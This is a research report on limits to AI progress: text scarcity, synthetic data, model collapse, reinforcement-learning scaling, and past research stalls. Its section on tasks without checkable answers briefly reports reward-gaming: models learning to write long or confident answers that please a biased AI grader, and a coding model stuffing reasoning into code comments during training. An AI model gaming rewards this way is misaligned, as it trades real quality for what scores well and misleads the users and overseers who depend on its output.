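These methods make up for scarce text with much more computation. Training the five-model ensemble took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training on 200 million tokens would take under the 20-token rule. At the same ratio, training on 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, 150 times the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Strong weight decay on a single model gives over half of the ensemble's gain for about a tenth of the compute, so developers would probably start with that.

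It is hard to tell whether the gains would hold at full scale. The largest text in the 2025 experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each training method and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate for all of them as the text grew, which would keep the gain constant at any scale. But the fitted curves have slightly different floors, the values where the loss levels off, ranging from 1.89 to 1.96. At 33 trillion tokens, the ordinary method would be only about 0.1 above its floor, so the uncertainty about the floors is larger than the gain.

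Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result by giving an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further training on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three math tests when combined, while one copy trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of the difference came from better settings, which, together with repeated passes, raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

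### Having AI models rewrite the text

Synthetic data usually begins with human text. A language model, often a fairly small one, rewrites a web page as something like a tutorial, a table, or a set of questions and answers. For example, a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method of forecasting can be turned into a question. Rewriting adds no new facts unless the language model supplies some from its own training, but a model trained on the rewritten text learns a fact more reliably if the fact appears in several forms.

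Developers already train on synthetic text on a large scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of Nvidia's models, describes 2.1 trillion new tokens made by rewriting web pages just below the top quality level. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture that includes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

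Rewritten text works best in a mixture with human text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared mixtures by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained only on web text. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the mixture's gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which developers can also do with a filter.

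In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found a benefit even with filtered text. They generated over a trillion tokens in various styles and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. A model trained on high-quality web text averaged 11.8 across 12 tests. Replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 13.0. Rewriting can therefore enlarge the stock of useful text by adding pages that a filter would normally discard.

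The generator does not have to be large. In the same experiments, text from a generator with 1 billion parameters produced a better model than text from one with 27 billion. Varied text mattered more than complete, consistently formatted text. One generator completed only 68% of its math solutions but trained better models than one that followed instructions more reliably but began about three-quarters of its outputs with the same word. Small generators also make rewriting cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours on H100s. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 million chip-hours, or $9 million at $3 an hour.

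### How much human text a rewrite can replace

Text is cheap to generate but expensive to train on, and a rewritten token can be worth much less than a human one. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. The original text had 200 million tokens and the rewrites had about 3.7 billion. Training on both was worth as much as having 1.48 times the original amount of human text, so it took almost 40 synthetic tokens to match one more human token. The benefit had nearly stopped growing by the 32nd rewrite.

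Inserting explanations into the original documents worked better. At 32 points in each document, the generator wrote out the reasoning that leads from the preceding text to the text that follows. The gain rose to 1.8 times and showed less sign of levelling off. But the generator, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on trillions of tokens, and its explanations may have included some knowledge from that training.

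Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains from a generator trained for the task. They rewarded it for text that read well, stayed faithful to the source, and covered what the new model had not yet learned. Whenever that model stopped improving, they retrained the generator and generated another batch of text. They tested models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, each limited to a tenth of the text recommended for its size. For these models, the generated text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simply repeating the original text. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% on nine tests, slightly more than the 57.8% for a model with unlimited fresh text.

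That last comparison probably overstates the value of rewriting, because most of the tests are questions and much of the rewritten text is in question-and-answer form. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage, the model with fresh text still scored higher, 56.5% to 53.9%. Niklaus and colleagues found the same weakness on that test.

Wider use of synthetic text has given mixed results. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 594 million parameters came within five points on multiple-choice tests of a similar Qwen model, which Alibaba had trained on far more text. The Pleias model did worse on tests of broad knowledge, as one would expect from so few sources. When Niklaus and colleagues tried the same dataset, it scored 10.0,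 compared with 13.8 for the best filtered web text. The two teams used different models and tests, but their results differ enough to cast doubt on whether synthetic text can replace the web.

There is less evidence on larger models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company that sells data curation, reports that its synthetic data beat an earlier synthetic dataset by 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.6 points at 8 billion, so the advantage hardly shrank with size. Kang and colleagues, however, predicted from their scaling laws that synthetic text would help large models less than small ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), where web text was not in short supply, an 8-billion-parameter model gained about equally from 10 billion tokens of web text, rewritten text or a mixture of the two, with average scores of 43.9% to 44.1%.

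### Problems with answers that a computer can check

Synthetic data can add something new when a computer can check it. Pleias took about 3,000 math problems, changed the numbers at random and recalculated the answers. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned from 100 million geometry problems and proofs that a program generated without human examples. The rules of mathematics determine whether such material is correct, so developers can produce as much of it as their computing power allows. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, which turns ordinary pretraining text into mathematical training data on a large scale.

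Starting from public datasets, Nvidia generated questions in many subjects and filtered out duplicates and badly formed ones. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding this material to a training run of 100 billion tokens raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Its average math score rose only from 87.6% to 87.9%. Nvidia modelled the new questions on the kind found in benchmarks, so part of the GPQA gain may reflect familiarity with the format rather than better knowledge of science.

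Checking a model's answers is harder outside mathematics and programming. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether an account of a medieval law is accurate. For facts like that, developers still depend on what people have written down.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

If AI models learn mainly from the output of earlier models, each generation can lose some of the variety in the original text, starting with rare cases. Researchers call this model collapse.

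Suppose a collection of 1,000 sentences includes one about the quokka, a small Australian marsupial. A perfect model of this collection would mention quokkas once in every thousand sentences on average. If it writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none mentions a quokka is 0.999^1000, or 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences would never mention quokkas, and neither would later models trained the same way. After ten generations, the chance that quokkas have disappeared is about 84%. The frequencies of other topics also change at random until, after enough generations, only one topic is left.

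In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved that this happens even if every model copies its training data perfectly, because each sample is finite. They also trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Later models performed worse and began to make errors that the first would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that "had been translated into more than 100 languages". When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

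Collapse in these experiments depended on discarding most of the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained generations of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When the stories each generation wrote replaced the previous ones, the loss rose every time. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

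They also proved a version of this result for straight-line fits, a simple statistical model. If new data replace old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error that generation i adds shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays below a fixed limit, however many generations there are.

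Accumulating data does not guarantee a good result. In the same study, models that generate pictures of faces still got slowly worse, losing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which too much accumulated synthetic data left a model worse than one trained on real data alone. The kind of synthetic data also matters. Kang and colleagues saw signs of collapse with textbooks a model had written from scratch, but not with rewritten web pages.

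Model collapse is therefore unlikely to cause a stall. Developers keep their old datasets and don't have to train on unfiltered output from their models. The greater risk is to knowledge that people have not yet written down, because AI-written pages make new human accounts harder to find. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people's real interactions with AI systems to become more valuable.

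### Video, work records and paid experts

Video is the largest untapped source by volume. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video every minute, or some 260 million a year. If someone spoke at 150 words a minute throughout, transcripts would give about 3 trillion tokens a year, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's training set. The pictures contain far more data. Google's Gemini models have typically turned each second of video into about 260 tokens, which would make a year of uploads roughly 250 trillion tokens.

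Most of those tokens would be repetitive, because one second of a video usually looks much like the next. It is also unclear how much a model can learn about law, programming or proofs from pictures. In its 2024 study of the limits on AI scaling through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that images, audio and video would plausibly triple the data available for training. Video may help more with abilities that are hard to describe in text, such as judging how objects move.

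Developers could also train on records of people at work, including the drafts, corrections and messages that lead to a finished product. The web mostly contains only the product, such as a published report. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their past jobs. If 100 million office workers each typed 2,000 words on 250 days a year, they would produce about 67 trillion tokens annually, two-thirds as much as all the good text on the public web. But employers own most of this material, much of it is confidential, and a large part is routine messages.

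Companies also pay experts to write problems, solutions and grading guides. Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That buys about 6.4 million hours of work a year. Even if the experts typed 40 words a minute without a break, they would produce about 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's training set. A trillion tokens at that price would cost about $27 billion, so commissioned work is useful mainly for teaching skills that the web covers badly.

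### Does the shortage of text pass the three tests?

Developers probably already have too little of the best text, and will run short of good text in general within a few years if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. They train on their best pages repeatedly and pay to rewrite weaker ones, which they would have less reason to do if good new text were plentiful.

Substitutes for new text exist, but they stretch the stock by a limited factor. At the low end of Yu and Xiong's main results, rewriting text is worth 3.4 times as much as repeating it, and strong weight decay and ensembling could add a further factor of up to 3.75. If these gains multiplied in full, 100 trillion tokens would go almost 13 times as far as with repetition alone. The 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that gains from rewriting and ensembling do combine, but nobody has shown that they multiply in full.

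How long that would last depends on how fast compute grows. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and the need for text grows 2.2-fold with it, a factor of 13 would cover just over three years. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the same factor would cover almost 13 years, or about 24 if human writing also grew by 10% a year. But slower compute growth would also delay the methods that need the most computation.

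The text shortage would last for decades because human writing grows slowly, but it would limit AI progress less than its length suggests. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though their pretraining loss hardly changed. A lack of text could stall progress only if the later stages of training also stopped delivering gains, or if they needed better pretrained models than developers can train on the remaining text.

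## Can trial-and-error training and longer reasoning take over from pretraining?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can drive much of AI progress, but they cannot replace pretraining. They need little new human text, and results from 2026 show that they still improve models. But each tenfold increase in compute improves models only about as much as the previous one, and reinforcement learning works best on a model that is already well pretrained. The early gains took little compute because developers had hardly begun to scale up reinforcement learning. Some companies now use as much compute for it as for pretraining, so further gains depend on how fast the total supply of compute grows.

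### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the answers, but not worked solutions. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

In a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If double-checking a calculation tends to lead to correct answers, the model will do it more often, even though nobody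 wrote an example for it to copy.

Trial-and-error training can produce a lot of training material from a small set of problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 math problems. In each of 200 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a larger model that learned to reason by trial and error without first seeing any examples of written-out reasoning.

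People still have to supply the problems and the checks. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that supplying them is now most of the work at Scale AI, which helps Meta, Apple and Google DeepMind train their models.

The model also has to succeed occasionally before it can learn. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would fail all 16 attempts 99.8% of the time. A model's initial chance of success comes from pretraining.

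### How little each attempt teaches

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single yes or no after thousands of tokens. Toby Ord estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can partly predict the next token, so for most of pretraining each token provides only about 3 bits of new information.

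An attempt at a hard math problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, and the result gives the model at most one bit. Pretraining therefore offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token. For programming jobs that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that an attempt might use a million tokens, which would make the ratio about 3 million. The model gets the full bit only if it had a 50% chance of success. If it had a 10% chance, the result is more predictable and carries 0.47 bits on average.

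Ord noted that these figures are only upper limits. Developers can give partial credit for an incomplete solution, and a bit of information about whether a method works may be far more useful than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 1.6 million attempts could have given the model at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, yet the model became clearly better at mathematics. The information argument helps explain why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but it can't be used to predict how much a model will improve.

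### What OpenAI's charts imply

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025, Ord looked for a direct measure of the gains. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. One showed the score rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other with more inference compute. A later chart covered the training of o1 and its successor o3. The last two columns below, recalculated from Ord's readings, show how much more compute would raise a score from 20% to 80%.

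| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Needed for 20% to 80%, straight line | Needed for 20% to 80%, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 4,300-fold | 11,000-fold |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 7,400-fold | 4,500-fold |

The straight-line column assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. In the o1 training chart, the score rose 33 points over two tenfold increases, or 16.5 points each. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes 60/16.5 = 3.64 tenfold increases, and 10^3.64 is about 4,300. Because no score can pass 100%, the S-curve column instead assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises steadily. Ord's round figure of 10,000 is near the top of the resulting range. By that figure,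 reinforcement learning takes twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a tenfold increase in training has about the same effect as a threefold increase in reasoning length.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier studies had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference, which is three tenfold increases. Doubling that to six implies that a step of the same size would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. This conversion is rough, partly because one of the two studies used board games.

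### Why the early gains were cheap

If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to total training compute. The next tenfold increase, from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute, raises the total by about 80%. The one after that multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 times the pretraining compute to 11 times.

Ord thought that o1 and o3 were probably at the low end of this range. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In a paper version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which further gains would take far more compute.

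Longer reasoning has a different problem, because it adds to the cost every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it was probably built on. On a set of hard math problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would have added only 6 of those points if the answers had stayed the same length, and attributed the other 28 to reasoning up to 30 times as long. By this estimate, longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain on this test, 63% on a science test and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

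### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agreeing that inference often gives more for the same increase in compute but arguing that the extra cost doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later.

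Another objection in the reply is that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read off charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The paper version of Ord's argument partly addresses this by including a copy of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirm that both charts span a 100-fold range of compute. But the 10,000-fold figure still comes from one company's early models and one kind of math test.

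Epoch AI's strongest point was that better training methods can make the curve steeper. In one set of experiments, an improved method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard one. If OpenAI's methods improved that much, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times as much. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so nobody outside the large companies knows whether the improvement holds at their scale.

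### Curves from longer training runs

Those experiments come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance grows with training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times C_mid.

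The curve predicted long runs well. When the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, the next 50,000 followed it closely. Many changes to the method only helped the model approach its ceiling faster, but some raised the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. When a run levels off, the developer may therefore need a better method or a better model, not just more compute.

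In several reports from 2026, the gains from training had not yet levelled off. Microsoft AI reports that gains rose linearly with the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern, with steady improvement on tasks the model had not trained on. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model kept improving its coding.

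Companies have good reason to publish their best curves. A straight line on such a chart is also weak evidence about the next hundredfold increase, because it may be only the middle of an S-curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs and found that they fit about equally well. When the runs continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

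### How much compute it takes now

Few developers publish how they divide their compute, but the share for reinforcement learning has grown. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. For Composer 1.5, Cursor used more compute after pretraining than the base model's original developer had used to pretrain it.

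The best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning seems to depend on the total compute budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. With a small budget, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% in the smallest model compared. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss did better, and those pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

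Cursor's choices fit this result. It improved Composer twice by further training the same pretrained model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But in May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. It would have had less reason to do this if it expected reinforcement learning alone to keep delivering large gains.

It is unclear how much of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of gains came only from training after pretraining. Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, thinks it very likely that o1 and o3 had different bases. If so, some of the improvement came from pretraining.

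### New abilities or old ones made reliable?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using abilities it already has, pretraining limits what it can achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 80% of the time but never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 40%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B at least once, for an average of 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

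In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had many. On one math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The team concluded that the training made models more reliable at using methods they already knew, but sometimes made them lose other methods.

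Nesov pointed out that the two models' curves crossed at nearly the same number of attempts, whichever version of reinforcement learning the team used. With more training, they crossed at fewer attempts. If this holds in general, the original model's score at the crossing could be an upper limit on what any amount of this training achieves.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems that the original model had solved, and for four of six that the trained model had solved. Guessing can't explain the results in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. Even so, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions against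 treating the score after many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model can solve by reasoning.

Later work found cases where training increased the number of problems a model could solve. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both the average score and the best of several attempts rising throughout training. Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same model. After training on mathematics, it solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than before on many math tests. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

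Cheng and colleagues explain both results by a change in how often the model picks each strategy. Training can make a rare but useful strategy common, so the model solves more problems, or make it even rarer, so the model fails problems it used to solve. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model. These strategies were not necessarily new, since a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

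The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues show most clearly how training affects individual choices. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. The share of puzzles the larger models solved within 16 attempts hardly changed.

The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning mostly builds on abilities the model gained in pretraining, but this limits progress less than it seems. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 200 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. The model hasn't learned any new steps, but for a customer who can't check hundreds of attempts, it has gained a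 new ability.

### Tasks without checkable answers

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that o1 improved most over GPT-4o in fields where a computer can check the answer. No program can tell whether a business plan is wise or an essay is insightful. If gains stay in the checkable fields, AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming while progress elsewhere slows.

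Gains from reinforcement learning carry over unevenly to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models on the same math problems. Both got better at math, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else. Ord expects this narrowness to matter more as reinforcement learning grows. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

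Developers can extend the training by having another AI model grade answers for qualities that a simple program can't assess. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a pair of models, describes reserving 32 chips for an AI judge in each stage of reinforcement learning. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health. An AI judge's mistakes become part of the training. If it gives higher grades to long or confident answers, the model will learn to write them whether or not they are right.

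Even programming, where tests check the code, has this problem. Cursor also rewards good style and communication, and during training its model began putting long stretches of reasoning into code comments. The company added rewards to correct such habits as they appeared. This works when people can see what has gone wrong, which is harder with advice whose results take years to appear.

This kind of slowdown might not show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, because most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check. Progress on the index would then be faster than progress across all the work people do.

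### What would happen if compute growth slowed

Diminishing returns have not yet caused a visible slowdown. The 24-point rise on the index from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 took 15 months, while an equal rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall again during this period. But the supply of compute will be a tighter limit from now on, since a developer that already uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning can at most double that amount without more chips.

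The table shows how long compute would take to grow enough for another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if all of the gain had to come from one kind of training.

| Source of the gain | Increase needed | At fivefold growth a year | At 1.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with enough text | 100-fold | 2.9 years | 11 years |
| Reinforcement learning, at Ord's estimate | 1,000,000-fold | 8.6 years | 34 years |
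| Reinforcement learning, if each tenfold increase brought twice the gain | 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 17 years |

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took less than three years, so one such step in 34 years would be about 8% of that pace, slow enough to count as a stall. Progress would slow that much only if Ord's estimate held over a far wider range than anyone has tested, compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, and pretraining and training methods stopped improving. If each tenfold increase in compute brought twice the gain, progress would be slow but not stalled.

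Better methods are the most likely substitute for the missing compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning of language models is only about two years old, and developers are still finding simple improvements, such as the more precise arithmetic that raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning can also help as its cost falls. Compute could grow slowly for decades, but that would stall progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning only if developers also ran short of better methods.

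## Why have other hard research programmes stalled?

Most famous halts in research came from rising costs, politics or lost sponsors, often after a technical problem that insiders already knew about. Complete surprises were rarer, and few held a field back for twenty years on their own. This history gives some reason to expect obstacles to AI progress that nobody has foreseen, but it isn't enough to estimate their probability reliably.

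### The argument from unknown obstacles

Nobody can measure an obstacle that no one has noticed, so the case for worrying about such obstacles rests on a general argument:

1. Hard research programmes often meet obstacles that their leaders did not foresee.
2. AI development is a hard research programme.
3. Some probability therefore belongs to a halt that nobody can now describe.

Ege Erdil made a version of this argument in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil was unwilling to put the probability that more computing power would be enough to produce economically transformative AI much above 50%. He thought something important could be missing, even if each particular candidate was unlikely to be it. If a field faced twenty unrelated obstacles, each with a 2% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1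 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The twenty and the 2% are invented, and nobody knows the real numbers.

Few people would reject the conclusion that a stall has only "some probability", but they disagree about how much. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives three forecasts of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. After the forecasters allowed for factors outside their model, their median dates moved from 2028 to 2030, from 2027 to 2028 and from 2032 to 2033. These delays of one or two years are much shorter than a stall. The argument for a stall depends on obstacles that were both unforeseen and able to hold a field back for decades.

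### AI after the Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for his view of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that 25 years of work had produced much less than researchers had promised, and singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause.

Early AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means checking about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking over 2 trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast could look fewer than two moves further ahead. Programs did better when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject, such as how chemical structures affect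 measurements of a molecule's mass, but that knowledge did not help with other subjects.

John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Many of them had misjudged how hard it would be to get around. Programs that learn from examples eventually got around it in some areas. In 2016, 43 years after Lighthill's report, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional at Go, a game with far more possible moves than chess, by using neural networks to pick out the few moves worth searching.

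British confidence in AI took almost a decade to recover. The next big public effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982. But according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the report did not stop AI research worldwide. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during what popular histories call the first "AI winter".

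Haigh also finds political causes for the cuts that did happen. The council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred the military's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military use, out of concern about the military's power over universities. Neither decision depended on a new discovery about the limits of AI. But membership figures do not measure how fast the programs were improving, so they cannot rule out a technical slowdown.

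### The collapse of expert systems

The slump that began in the late 1980s was deeper. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down "if these conditions hold, do this" rules, tested them on known cases, and corrected those that gave wrong answers. The best-known system, XCON, worked out which parts customers needed when they ordered a computer from the manufacturer DEC. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

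The problem with expert systems was maintaining their rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, as Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). Other companies found that they had to hire AI specialists to run software meant to replace experts, and a shortage of these specialists had pushed up their wages. Most companies could not afford them. The American military abandoned its main self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987.

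Drew McDermott of Yale had described this collapse in advance. At a conference in 1984, he sketched a worst case in which, within five years, the military's vehicles failed, the start-ups closed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it very likely. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that another speaker, Roger Schank, had identified part of the cause. Schank warned that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and that executives would turn against AI when those groups produced less than expected. A representative of the military's research agency thought government funding would probably continue.

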